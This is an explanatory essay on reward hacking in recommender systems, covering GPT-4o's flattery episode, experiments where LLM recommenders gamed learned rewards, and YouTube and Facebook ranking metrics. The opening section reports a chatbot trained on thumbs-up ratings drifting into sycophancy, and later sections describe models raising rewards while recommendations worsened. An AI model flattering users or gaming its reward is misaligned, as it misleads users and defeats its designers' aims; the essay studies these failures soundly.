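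OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the models behave. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

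Adding a reward can change which answer scores highest even if every existing weight stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and ratings have no weight, the honest answer wins. The two tie at 1.05 when ratings have a weight of 0.5, and the flattering answer wins at any higher weight. Similarly, the increase in X's like weight made its penalties count for relatively less.

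OpenAI's checks before release failed in a way that people who tune feeds would recognize. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the users' response. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal used in the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the ratings were misleading.

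OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses the chatbot equivalent of clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that it could also reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy.

The episode is limited evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each of several changes "may have played a part". It didn't publish a comparison between models trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from them.

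GPT-4o also differs from a feed ranker in ways that weaken the parallel. It writes its own answers, so training could make the flattery itself more common. A ranker can only choose among posts that people have already made, so the supply of posts it rewards grows only if producers notice and respond. Testers could also judge GPT-4o's answers against OpenAI's written description of how the model should behave, and some answers are correct or incorrect, whereas there is no correct feed for a given user at a given time.

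The account describes a change in the model but gives no evidence that users' preferences shifted during the few days that version was available, so it is an example of reward hacking without demonstrated preference drift. OpenAI could restore the earlier model in about a day. A recommender platform can restore its old weights just as quickly, but its logs will still contain weeks or months of responses to the feed that the bad weights produced, and its next model will learn from them.

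## Training experiments in which recommenders exploited their reward

Almost any score used to train a feed can be exploited in theory, but a recommender might never learn to do so in ordinary training. Researchers have started to test this by training recommenders on a known reward and measuring the quality of their recommendations separately. In several of these experiments, the reward kept rising while the recommendations got worse. All of this work used records of past behaviour, such as purchases and ratings, and no live users saw the recommendations.

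### How a language model learns to recommend

Most of these experiments train a language model to write the name or code of the next item a person will choose. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to continue people's histories with the item that came next. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates several candidate items for a history, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones.

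Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, used an algorithm called GRPO for the second stage. For each history, their model generates 16 items. The simplest reward is 1 for the item the customer really chose next and 0 for anything else. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

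If one of the 16 items is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong item gets −0.26. Training makes the correct item more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that history. This happens often, because only one item out of thousands counts as correct in the log.

Tan and colleagues tried two graded rewards, which give every candidate a different score. The semantic reward measures how closely a candidate's text resembles that of the item the customer chose. The collaborative reward is the score that SASRec, an older and much smaller recommender, gives the candidate based on the same history.

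They tested the models on later choices kept out of training. The hit rate is the share of test cases in which the customer's actual choice appears in the model's top ten.

### Rewards that rose while accuracy fell

The table gives hit rates for two sets of Amazon review histories, one for industrial supplies and one for toys. The ranking penalty in the first row is larger for wrong items to which the model gave a higher probability.

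| Reward used in training | Industrial | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match plus ranking penalty | 17.07% | 11.25% |
| Exact match | 17.05% | 10.86% |
| Semantic | 5.87% | 5.56% |
| Collaborative (SASRec's score) | 8.89% | 4.37% |
| SASRec making the recommendations itself | 10.88% | 5.81% |

Both graded rewards kept rising during training even when accuracy was falling, which Tan and colleagues call reward hacking. The comparison favors exact match, however, because that reward and the hit rate measure the same thing. A model trained on the semantic reward gets no credit in the test for recommending a nearly identical drill from another brand. Even so, a fall from 17% to 6% is hard to explain by near misses alone.

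In the last row of the table, the language model trained on SASRec's scores made worse recommendations than SASRec itself. A model that maximised those scores perfectly would rank SASRec's top-scoring item first for every customer, so this one must have raised its average reward in an easier way.

Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniOneRec*, saw the same failure in an open-source recommender trained on Amazon histories. Accuracy dropped markedly when they replaced the ranking penalty with SASRec's scores, and they suggested reward hacking as a possible cause. Their result is only partly independent evidence, since four of them also worked on the earlier paper and the two training methods are nearly the same.

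A separate reward isn't necessary for this kind of failure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with an item the customer chose and another that stands in as rejected. It tries to widen the margin

β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]

where π is the model's current probability for an item, π₀ is its probability before this stage, and β is a constant. Suppose the chosen item's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and the rejected item's falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. With β at 0.1, the margin grows from 0 to 0.21, although the model has become less likely to recommend what the customer wanted. It has mostly learned to avoid something it would hardly ever have recommended. Tan and colleagues found that the margin and the accuracy also came apart when they trained a recommender with a version of DPO.

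According to the lay summary of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, recommenders trained on preference data can improve on their training objective while their recommendations stall or get worse, partly because training concentrates on a small set of comparisons. The proposed method, SIRIUS, adds signals to help the model separate relevant items from irrelevant ones. The summary reports consistent improvements on several benchmarks.

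### The part of the score that is the same for everyone

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for the shortcut in SASRec's scores. They used Amazon histories for beauty products (15,750 test customers and 7,819 items) and sports equipment (19,679 customers and 10,052 items). They fine-tuned a small language model on each dataset, then trained it for another 400 steps with SASRec's score as the reward. SASRec stayed frozen throughout, so its score for a given history and item never changed.

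Besides accuracy, Li and colleagues measured variety by counting how many different items the model ranked first for at least one customer. On the beauty data, this number fell from 1,317 to 837. On the sports data, it fell from 840 to 169 across almost 20,000 customers. They call this exposure collapse. It occurred on both datasets and with two ways of encoding items, with falls of 36% to 80%.

SASRec's own recommendations were much more varied, with 3,407 different items ranked first on the beauty data and 1,356 on the sports data. Its scores contained information about individual tastes, but the language model lost much of that variety in training.

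To find out why, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score(*u*, *i*) = *m*(*i*) + ε(*u*, *i*)

Here *m*(*i*) is item *i*'s average score over many customers' histories, which they estimated from a sample of 4,000. The residual, ε, is the difference between this customer's score and that average. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 6 points and a beard oil averages 2. For a man who buys beard products, the shampoo scores 5.5 and the oil 5. The raw score favours the shampoo, although it suits him less than it suits the average customer and the oil suits him far better than average.

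They then trained separate copies of the model on each part and on several other rewards. The table gives the results when each item's code is made up of several tokens based on its description.

| Reward | Beauty: different items ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different items ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
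| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Exact match plus ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| SASRec's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Score minus item average, rescaled | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Training with random rewards changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning itself didn't cause the collapse. A recommender trained on the item average alone put only 32 different beauty products in first place across 15,750 people. Removing the item average from the full score more than doubled the variety.

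Changing how much the average counts in the reward gives further evidence that the average contributes to the collapse. When Li and colleagues doubled its weight, the beauty model ranked only 358 different items first. Every reduction they tried after that increased the number, in all four combinations of dataset and item code. They note that these experiments don't measure how much of the original collapse each part caused.

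They also don't fully explain why the language model learned the average so much more readily than the residual. A likely reason is that the average trains the model to make the shampoo more likely for every history. To learn the residual, the model has to learn which customers want beard oil, and what it learns from one history may not apply to the next. In a short training run, it would therefore learn mostly the average. This would also explain why the language model in the earlier experiment did worse than SASRec.

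Whether the beauty result counts as reward hacking depends on the shop's goal. The hit rate went from 8.51% to 8.43%, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the training did harm only if the shop wanted to serve a wide range of tastes. The sports result is a clearer case because accuracy also fell significantly.

On both datasets, the hit rate fell for customers whose next choice was a moderately popular product, from 3.46% to 3.15% for beauty and from 1.23% to 0.54% for sports. The overall figure looked better because it included customers with common tastes.

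### What the corrections gained and cost

The simpler of Li and colleagues' two corrections, which they call centering, subtracts the item's average score. The other also divides the result by how much the item's score typically varies between customers. Without this division, an item whose scores vary widely can still receive very large rewards for some customers. Both corrections use averages computed once, before training, and leave SASRec unchanged.

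The gains in variety are large, but the accuracy results are mixed. On the beauty data, centering lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, a small but statistically significant loss. An item's average score partly reflects real popularity, and popular products are often what people buy next. On the sports data, both corrections were more accurate than the uncorrected reward but stayed below the starting model's 4.73%.

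The corrections also changed which customers the model served well. With rescaling, the hit rate for moderately popular products in the beauty data rose to 4.01%, higher than the starting model's. The rate for the most popular products was 14.16%, compared with 15.56% under the uncorrected reward.

The exact-match reward with its ranking penalty had a higher hit rate than either correction on both datasets in the table. Its training run used a larger learning rate, so the comparison isn't quite equal, but a designer who cares mainly about accuracy would have little reason to choose SASRec's scores, corrected or not. The reason to use the corrected scores is that they give more varied recommendations.

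More familiar remedies helped less. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Making it ten times as strong left 847 beauty products in first place instead of 837, perhaps because it was still too weak to matter. Subtracting points for popularity helped more, with 1,377 products in first place, but popularity accounted for only 38% of the variation in products' average scores on the beauty data and 67% on the sports data.

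Li and colleagues repeated the training with three frozen scorers other than SASRec, and variety fell every time. It fell most with a model that predicts whether a person will click on an item. After that training, only 43 different sports products appeared in first place. Commercial feeds also commonly use click predictors, but they normally sort posts by the predictions instead of training a language model on them.

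### When the reward is itself a guess

SASRec's scores are predictions, and so are the rewards in many other systems. Users rate or watch only a small part of a catalogue, so designers train a reward model to predict the missing responses. The recommender then searches for items with high predicted rewards, so it tends to find items that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a viewer would give each of 1,000 films 3 stars, and the reward model's predictions are typically off by half a star. The highest prediction will be about 4.6 stars on average, but the viewer will still give that film 3. The errors might cancel out over the whole catalogue, but choosing the highest prediction selects the most overestimated film.

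Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, found that their reward model predicted no better than a table of each item's average reward. Two standard methods, PPO and DPO, optimised for its predictions and did very badly on the paper's measures of recommendation quality. The experiments used logged data from three public datasets and one private one.

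Their alternative uses no reward model. It imitates past choices, weighting each by *e*^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the reward the user actually gave and λ is a setting. A five-star choice counts 2.7 times as much as a three-star one when λ is 2, 7.4 times as much when λ is 1, and about 55 times as much when λ is 0.5. A high λ makes the system copy past behaviour, good and bad, while a low λ makes it favour the highest-rated choices, including those rated highly by accident. Performance peaked at intermediate values of λ on all four datasets, and the method beat PPO and DPO.

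Chidambaram and colleagues describe the method as "immune to reward hacking". This is true in the sense that the method has no learned reward model whose errors it could exploit. But if *r* is watch time, it will still favour whatever people watched longest, whether or not they were glad afterwards that they had watched it.

Their mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. With noise of size σ in the rewards and *A* items in the catalogue, the new recommender's expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the old one's minus

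2σ√(2 log(2*A*/δ))

The fall that the guarantee allows grows very slowly with the size of the catalogue, which the paper presents as a strength. But for 10,000 items and 95% confidence, it is about 10σ. If ratings run from one to five stars and the noise σ is half a star, that is a fall of about five stars, which is more than the scale's four-star range. The measured results are therefore better evidence for the method than this theorem.

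Another approach is to keep the reward model but revise it during training. In *DARLR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) observe that recommenders trained on logs usually keep predicted rewards fixed, so an overrated item stays overrated however long training lasts. One component of their system selects users who are similar to the current user but not too similar to each other. Another uses those users' predicted responses to adjust the current user's rewards. The system also updates a penalty for uncertain predictions.

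Zhang and colleagues compared recommenders trained with frozen rewards to ones trained with revised rewards on two public datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand. The recommenders with revised rewards learned faster and ended with better results. The goal was long-term user satisfaction, which they define as the total reward over a sequence of recommendations.

This is evidence against freezing a poor estimate, but it doesn't test what happens when users' tastes change. The revisions reuse the same logs, so the system gets no new feedback. If everyone in the logs clicked on misleading headlines, data from similar users would only support giving those headlines a high reward.

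### Why held-out accuracy is also a proxy

In most of these experiments, researchers judge recommendations by how well they match choices kept out of training. This is a reasonable check on a reward because the recommender can't raise its score by memorising the answers. But it measures how well a system predicts what people did, which may not be what would have served them best.

Suppose a woman bought a water bottle after the old recommender showed it to her. The test counts a new model's suggestion as correct if it is the same bottle, even if she would have bought it without any recommendation, and as wrong if it is a better bottle she never saw. The selective feedback described earlier therefore affects testing as well as training, and favors systems that resemble the old recommender.

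Her choice may also be poor evidence of what she wanted. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, criticise the assumption that behaviour faithfully reveals people's interests, because real choices are often noisy and inconsistent. She might have bought the bottle as a gift, or regretted it the next day.

Such problems can be large when hit rates are low. With a hit rate of 8.5%, the test counts more than nine in ten lists as complete failures. Some of those lists probably contained products the customer would have liked, but the log doesn't record how many.

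Li and colleagues' extra experiments with two larger language models show that judging a reward by held-out accuracy alone can miss a loss of variety in the recommendations. Training on SASRec's scores raised the hit rate from 7.44% to 7.77% for one model and from 8.11% to 8.21% for the other, but the number of different products in first place fell by 23% and 41%, respectively.

Variety isn't a safe substitute, though. A system that recommended a random product to each beauty customer would put about 6,800 different items in first place, far more than any of the trained models, and would please almost nobody. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting accuracy and variety together, but neither measures whether customers were better off. A fixed log also can't show an induced shift, because the people in it never saw the new recommendations.

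Only live use can fill that gap, and little evidence from it is public. The best-known system of this type is OneRec, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou runs on a platform with 400 million daily users. Kong and colleagues cite significant improvements from OneRec, but note that such results depend on private data and closed code. Their own open framework, MiniOneRec, is modelled on OneRec but is a separate system, so its trouble with SASRec's scores does not show that Kuaishou's reward failed. That trouble is still a reason to want Kuaishou's measurements of how users' feeds changed as the reward rose.

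## Platform records of rankings that exploited their metric

Companies rarely publish how people's feeds changed as a ranking's reward went up, but some have described their own mistakes, and employees have leaked accounts of others. Like medical case reports, these records describe one case in detail but usually have nothing to compare it with.

These records also tend to mix several causes. If a platform rewards comments and its feeds fill up with quarrels, the ranker may have promoted quarrels that people were already having. Producers (anyone who posts to reach an audience) may have noticed that quarrels reach many people and started more of them. Or users may enjoy quarrels, in which case the feed got worse only by someone else's standard. Giving comments less weight would probably reduce the quarrels whatever the cause, but if users enjoy them, it would also take away something they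 want.

### How a forum's recommender found the clickbait

The simplest case comes from LessWrong, a discussion forum known for long essays on reasoning and AI. Its developers wanted the front page to recommend good posts, old and new. They used a commercial recommendation engine, Recombee, and gave it three signals: whether a reader clicked on a post, scrolled as far as the comments, and voted. One developer describes the result in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*.

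Early on, a randomly chosen group that was shown posts picked by a new recommendation engine clicked on them 20–30% more often than the control group. The developer examined the engine's choices and found that it got the extra clicks by showing the most clickbait-like posts, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". Authors had had little chance to write titles for the engine, so the ranker itself probably caused the shift towards clickbait.

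The developers rotated the recommendations because the engine kept repeating the top of its list. They also imposed a fixed quota by age: 50% of recommended posts had to be more than a year old, 30% between 30 days and a year, and 20% newer than that. The quota forces the engine to go further down its list, though it has nothing to do with titles. The developers kept the quota even though it lowered the click-through rate.

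The developers kept judging recommendations by click-through rates and their own inspection because votes had problems as a measure of quality. Few readers vote, and those who do seem to vote for clickbait at least as readily as for other posts. They also vote less on older posts, perhaps only because voting on an old post feels pointless.

The developer's judgement is therefore the only evidence that the first version was worse. That is enough to call this reward hacking, since the designers' goal was to recommend posts they thought were good, but it doesn't establish that readers regretted their clicks.

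### From clicks to watch time to satisfaction at YouTube

Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommender, gives a longer account of a similar case in the company statement *On YouTube's recommendation system*. The stated goal was to help people find videos that they want to watch and that give them value. YouTube first used clicks as a proxy for this goal.

By 2011, staff had noticed that a click doesn't mean someone watched the video. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The titles and thumbnails suggest match footage, but the videos she opens show a person in a bedroom talking about it. If she opens four of these before finding the footage, a system that rewards clicks counts all five clicks as successes.

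YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Judged by views alone, the change would have been a failure. Goodrow presents the fall as worth accepting for more valuable recommendations, but the fall alone can't confirm that the recommendations were more valuable. Recommending longer videos would also reduce views, whether or not the videos were better, because a viewer with an hour to spare can watch twelve five-minute videos but only six ten-minute ones.

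Watch time was also a flawed metric, because people sometimes stayed up late watching random videos and regretted it. In 2015, staff noticed sensational tabloid videos appearing on homepages and demoted them. Watch time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with watch time without the demotions.

This is an odd result for a system already trying to increase watch time. One likely explanation is that it optimized over a short horizon. Like clickbait, a tabloid video can hold a viewer's attention tonight but make her less likely to come back next week.

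A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", measured by viewer surveys, sharing, likes and dislikes. In the surveys, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't fill in a survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Fortune also reported two newer metrics, total time on site and "quality watch time".

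Goodrow adds that the importance of each signal depends on the person. If someone shares every video, including those she rates one or two stars, the system should learn to give her shares little weight. This would ease the earlier problem of users who respond at different rates, if the system has some ratings from her or from people like her.

Satisfaction was also an imperfect proxy, because some viewers are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube doesn't want to recommend. YouTube has human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or potentially harmful, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes the videos that the model flags. In 2019, this cut US watch time of such "borderline" videos from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%. YouTube overrode its users' ratings in this case, as LessWrong's developers had overridden clicks and votes.

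YouTube still describes a similar problem with watch time. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed*, Beaupré, a director at YouTube, describes a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Producers can cause this deliberately by promising a revelation and postponing it. YouTube's help page for creators now lists "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals.

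All of this comes from the company itself, which presents each problem along with its solution. For example, Goodrow gives no satisfaction scores from before and after the 2012 change, so outsiders can't check whether watch time served viewers better than clicks had.

### Why watch time favours long videos

On short-video apps, rewarding watch time can favor longer videos even when viewers abandon them. If a viewer finishes a 15-second clip but quits a two-minute video after 30 seconds, a system that rewards seconds watched gives the longer video twice the reward of the clip.

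*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, 2022) examines how video length biases recommendations on Kuaishou's app. Long videos get more watch time, so a platform that optimizes for watch time recommends them more often. They then make up more of the training data, and the next model can exaggerate the imbalance and overlook what users are interested in.

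*DVR* (2022) found that several recommendation models predicted too much watch time for long videos and too little for short ones. As a result, they recommended almost no short videos, and many of the long ones they chose didn't match users' preferences. To test the measure itself, the paper also included a recommender that ranks videos by length and ignores the user.

An alternative is to reward the share of the video watched. The finished clip then scores 100% and the abandoned video 25%, but this measure favors very short clips, which people can finish before they decide whether they like them. Tubefilter (2021) reports that a creator asked whether watching half of a five-minute video is better or worse than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. Goodrow answered that it depends on which video the viewer is likely to find more satisfying, so neither measure is enough to decide.

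A third option is to compare each view with views of videos of similar length. Suppose people watch 8 seconds of a typical 15-second clip and 45 seconds of a typical two-minute video. A 15-second clip watched to the end is then 7 seconds above average, and a two-minute video abandoned after 30 seconds is 15 seconds below. *DVR* bases its reward, "watch-time gain", on this comparison. Zhan's method works with a view's rank among views of videos of similar length, then converts the result back into seconds.

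None of these measures captures how much longer a person would have watched a video they finished. If a 10-second clip had been longer, one person might have watched for 12 seconds and another for a minute, but both records show 10 seconds. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) treats the time each person would have watched as the real measure of interest, and estimates it for finished videos.

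The bias matters for other apps too. Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, citing a 2021 New York Times report, lists watching a video for an extended time among the actions TikTok predicts. X's ranking also includes a weight for seconds viewed.

These papers are better evidence about the ranker than the companies' accounts of their own history, because they compare models on the same stock of videos, so producers could not respond to the models by making longer ones. Zhan also reports that Kuaishou deployed the correction and that video consumption rose substantially. But consumption is close to the quantity that caused the problem, so the increase is weak evidence that viewers were happier.

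### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case, and it involved both the ranker and producers. The public record begins with *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), which announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts that start conversations. Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, warned publishers that they might lose traffic and said that Facebook would continue to demote posts that goad people into commenting.

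Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing, particularly of video, was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report, describes internal memos that point to a second motive, which was concern that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. People were also writing fewer original posts, and staff never fully worked out why.

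The proxy was a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the points from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same point values, except for event invitations. A significant comment had to have at least five tokens (roughly, words). The company could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

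A five-word insult to a stranger earned 9 points (30 for a comment, multiplied by 0.3 for a stranger), as much as nine likes at the full rate. The discount for strangers reflected the goal of bringing friends together, but it was too small to cancel the bonus for comments. The formula also did not account for whether a comment was kind.

Facebook settled on these numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The company also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write.

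The points therefore mixed at least two aims. A comment was valued partly for making people post more, which isn't the same as being meaningful to them. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, pointed out to CNN that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's usual measures. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Press accounts differ on time spent, perhaps because they rely on different documents. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, while the research note in Metz's report lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains.

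Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

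In November, a researcher at the company examined posts linking to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The pattern extended to 13 other popular publishers and websites. A publisher tracking its own figures would therefore see negative comments and traffic rise together. This doesn't establish that negative comments cause clicks, because a story about a scandal would attract both.

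Staff traced much of the trouble to reshares, among which misinformation and violent content were unusually common. A ranking component called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if the system expected comments or shares further along the chain of reshares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has a 1% chance of sharing a post, and that her share would lead to ten significant comments between strangers, worth 90 points in total. This adds 0.9 to the post's expected points, nearly as much as a like that was certain to happen, so the post could rise in her feed because of a quarrel among people she has never met.

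The formula, which staff had fitted to users' behaviour in late 2017, also stopped serving one of the company's own aims. Metz reports that by April 2018, MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

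### How producers adapted to the formula

Publishers could learn what Facebook rewarded without leaked documents. *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, which consists of unofficial notes, records advice that shares carried high weight. SocialNewsDesk's *How To Get More Comments on Your Facebook Posts*, a software vendor's guide for newsrooms, recommends choosing stories people want to comment on and share, and notes that emotional stories get more shares. The emotion needn't be anger, since the guide says the most shared stories drew more "love" and "haha" reactions.

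Political parties made more troubling adjustments. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team had moved from equal numbers of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the change in the algorithm. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but used what worked. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

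These are estimates by people with a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct. Spain was also in a crisis over Catalan independence. Hagey and Horwitz cite Constella Intelligence's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes in autumn 2017. That period began before the new ranking, so some of the increase may have had other causes. The researchers' interviews better support the narrower claim that parties in several countries believed the formula rewarded attacks and chose their posts accordingly.

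Some producers exploited the points more directly. The Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) found that until 2020 a comment of just "yes" or a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. Producers could therefore raise their posts in the feed by asking followers to type one character. Mosseri had announced that Facebook would demote this kind of bait, but for more than two years the comments it drew still raised a post's score.

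Facebook also used weights to promote its own features. To encourage people to stream live video, it gave live videos a weight of up to 600 times the normal value. According to an internal document, this caused several poor videos to spread extremely rapidly. The company capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### Four values for an angry face

Facebook had introduced five reactions as alternatives to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking treated each of them as worth five likes, because choosing one took an extra step and seemed to show stronger feeling. Merrill and Oremus trace the later cuts:

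| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

An employee warned early on that rewarding controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower values for particular reactions that year, but managers blocked the worldwide rollout at the last minute because they preferred not to value some emotions more than others.

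Zuckerberg had told a user that people could use the angry reaction to signal dislike. Users who followed that advice got more of what they disliked, because the reaction had a positive weight. A designer can gradually correct a weight that is too large or too small, but this one had the wrong sign for some users and the right sign for others. Someone who reacts angrily to a report of police corruption may well want more such reports. The "haha" reaction had a similar problem in Myanmar, where Metz reports that people took it as an insult on serious posts.

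Angry reactions supplied less than 2% of the points Facebook's ranking gave to angry, love and like reactions in 2020. Each week, Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points for each angry or love reaction and one for each like, anger contributed about 2.1 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Reason used the gap between love and anger to argue that the Post's story was misleading, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given all the new reactions the same weight because it took them as signs of stronger feeling.

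Facebook didn't single out anger for a reward, but even a small share of all points can decide the order of particular posts. A post with 100 angry reactions earned 500 points, more than one with 400 likes. Since angry reactions were concentrated on misinformation and toxic posts, the weight could have helped those posts considerably while making little difference to the average feed.

The last cut, which reduced the angry reaction's weight to zero, provides the strongest evidence in the Facebook record. Company data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. If users had come to Facebook for that content, their activity should have dropped. But at about the same time, Facebook also raised the love and sad reactions to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, so the cut may not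 explain all of the improvement.

Staff considered public relations as well as measurement when choosing zero. Metz quotes a planning document in which they asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

### Penalties that stopped working at high scores

Facebook also used demotions, which are penalties for posts that its systems classified as harmful. A common demotion halved the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually moved it well down the feed.

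In 2019, a data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. The penalty halved a post's score, but half a billion was still far more than a few hundred, so those posts stayed at the top. The penalty was therefore least effective on the posts that the reward favoured most, which were also the ones likely to reach the most people. Nobody had weakened it deliberately. Halving was reasonable for ordinary scores, but boosts elsewhere in the formula made some scores too high for it to work.

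### Which fixes managers accepted

Staff proposed changes to how reshares were ranked. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal document, describes a one-month test in countries at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The test tried three measures against inflammatory posts: limiting the speed of reshares, limiting their depth (how far a post could travel from its original author), and removing downstream MSI for shares. It assigned 1% to each measure and 1% to a control group.

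In early tests, reducing downstream MSI had lowered the spread of false content about politics and health, and Facebook made that change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

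That condition meant using MSI to evaluate changes intended to correct its own flaws. If angry comments count toward MSI, any change that removes them lowers MSI, even if it improves the feed. A harmful feature that raised the metric was therefore harder to remove than a harmless one that didn't. More than a year later, in August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

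Facebook objected to the reports as a whole more than to their details. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which were decades old. That is surely true, but the claim in the memos was narrower and concerned which posts the ranking rewarded. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking already considered likes, comments and shares. She also said Facebook had tested three versions before launch.

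In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, gave its formal reply. He accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and attributing false motives to staff, and argued that a company can reject a researcher's idea because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. He didn't discuss the point values or the April 2019 report. He had earlier told Verdict that polarising and hateful content discourages people from using Facebook in the long run. The result of the final angry-reaction cut fits that view, but the condition in Stepanov's memo suggests managers weren't willing to rely on it.

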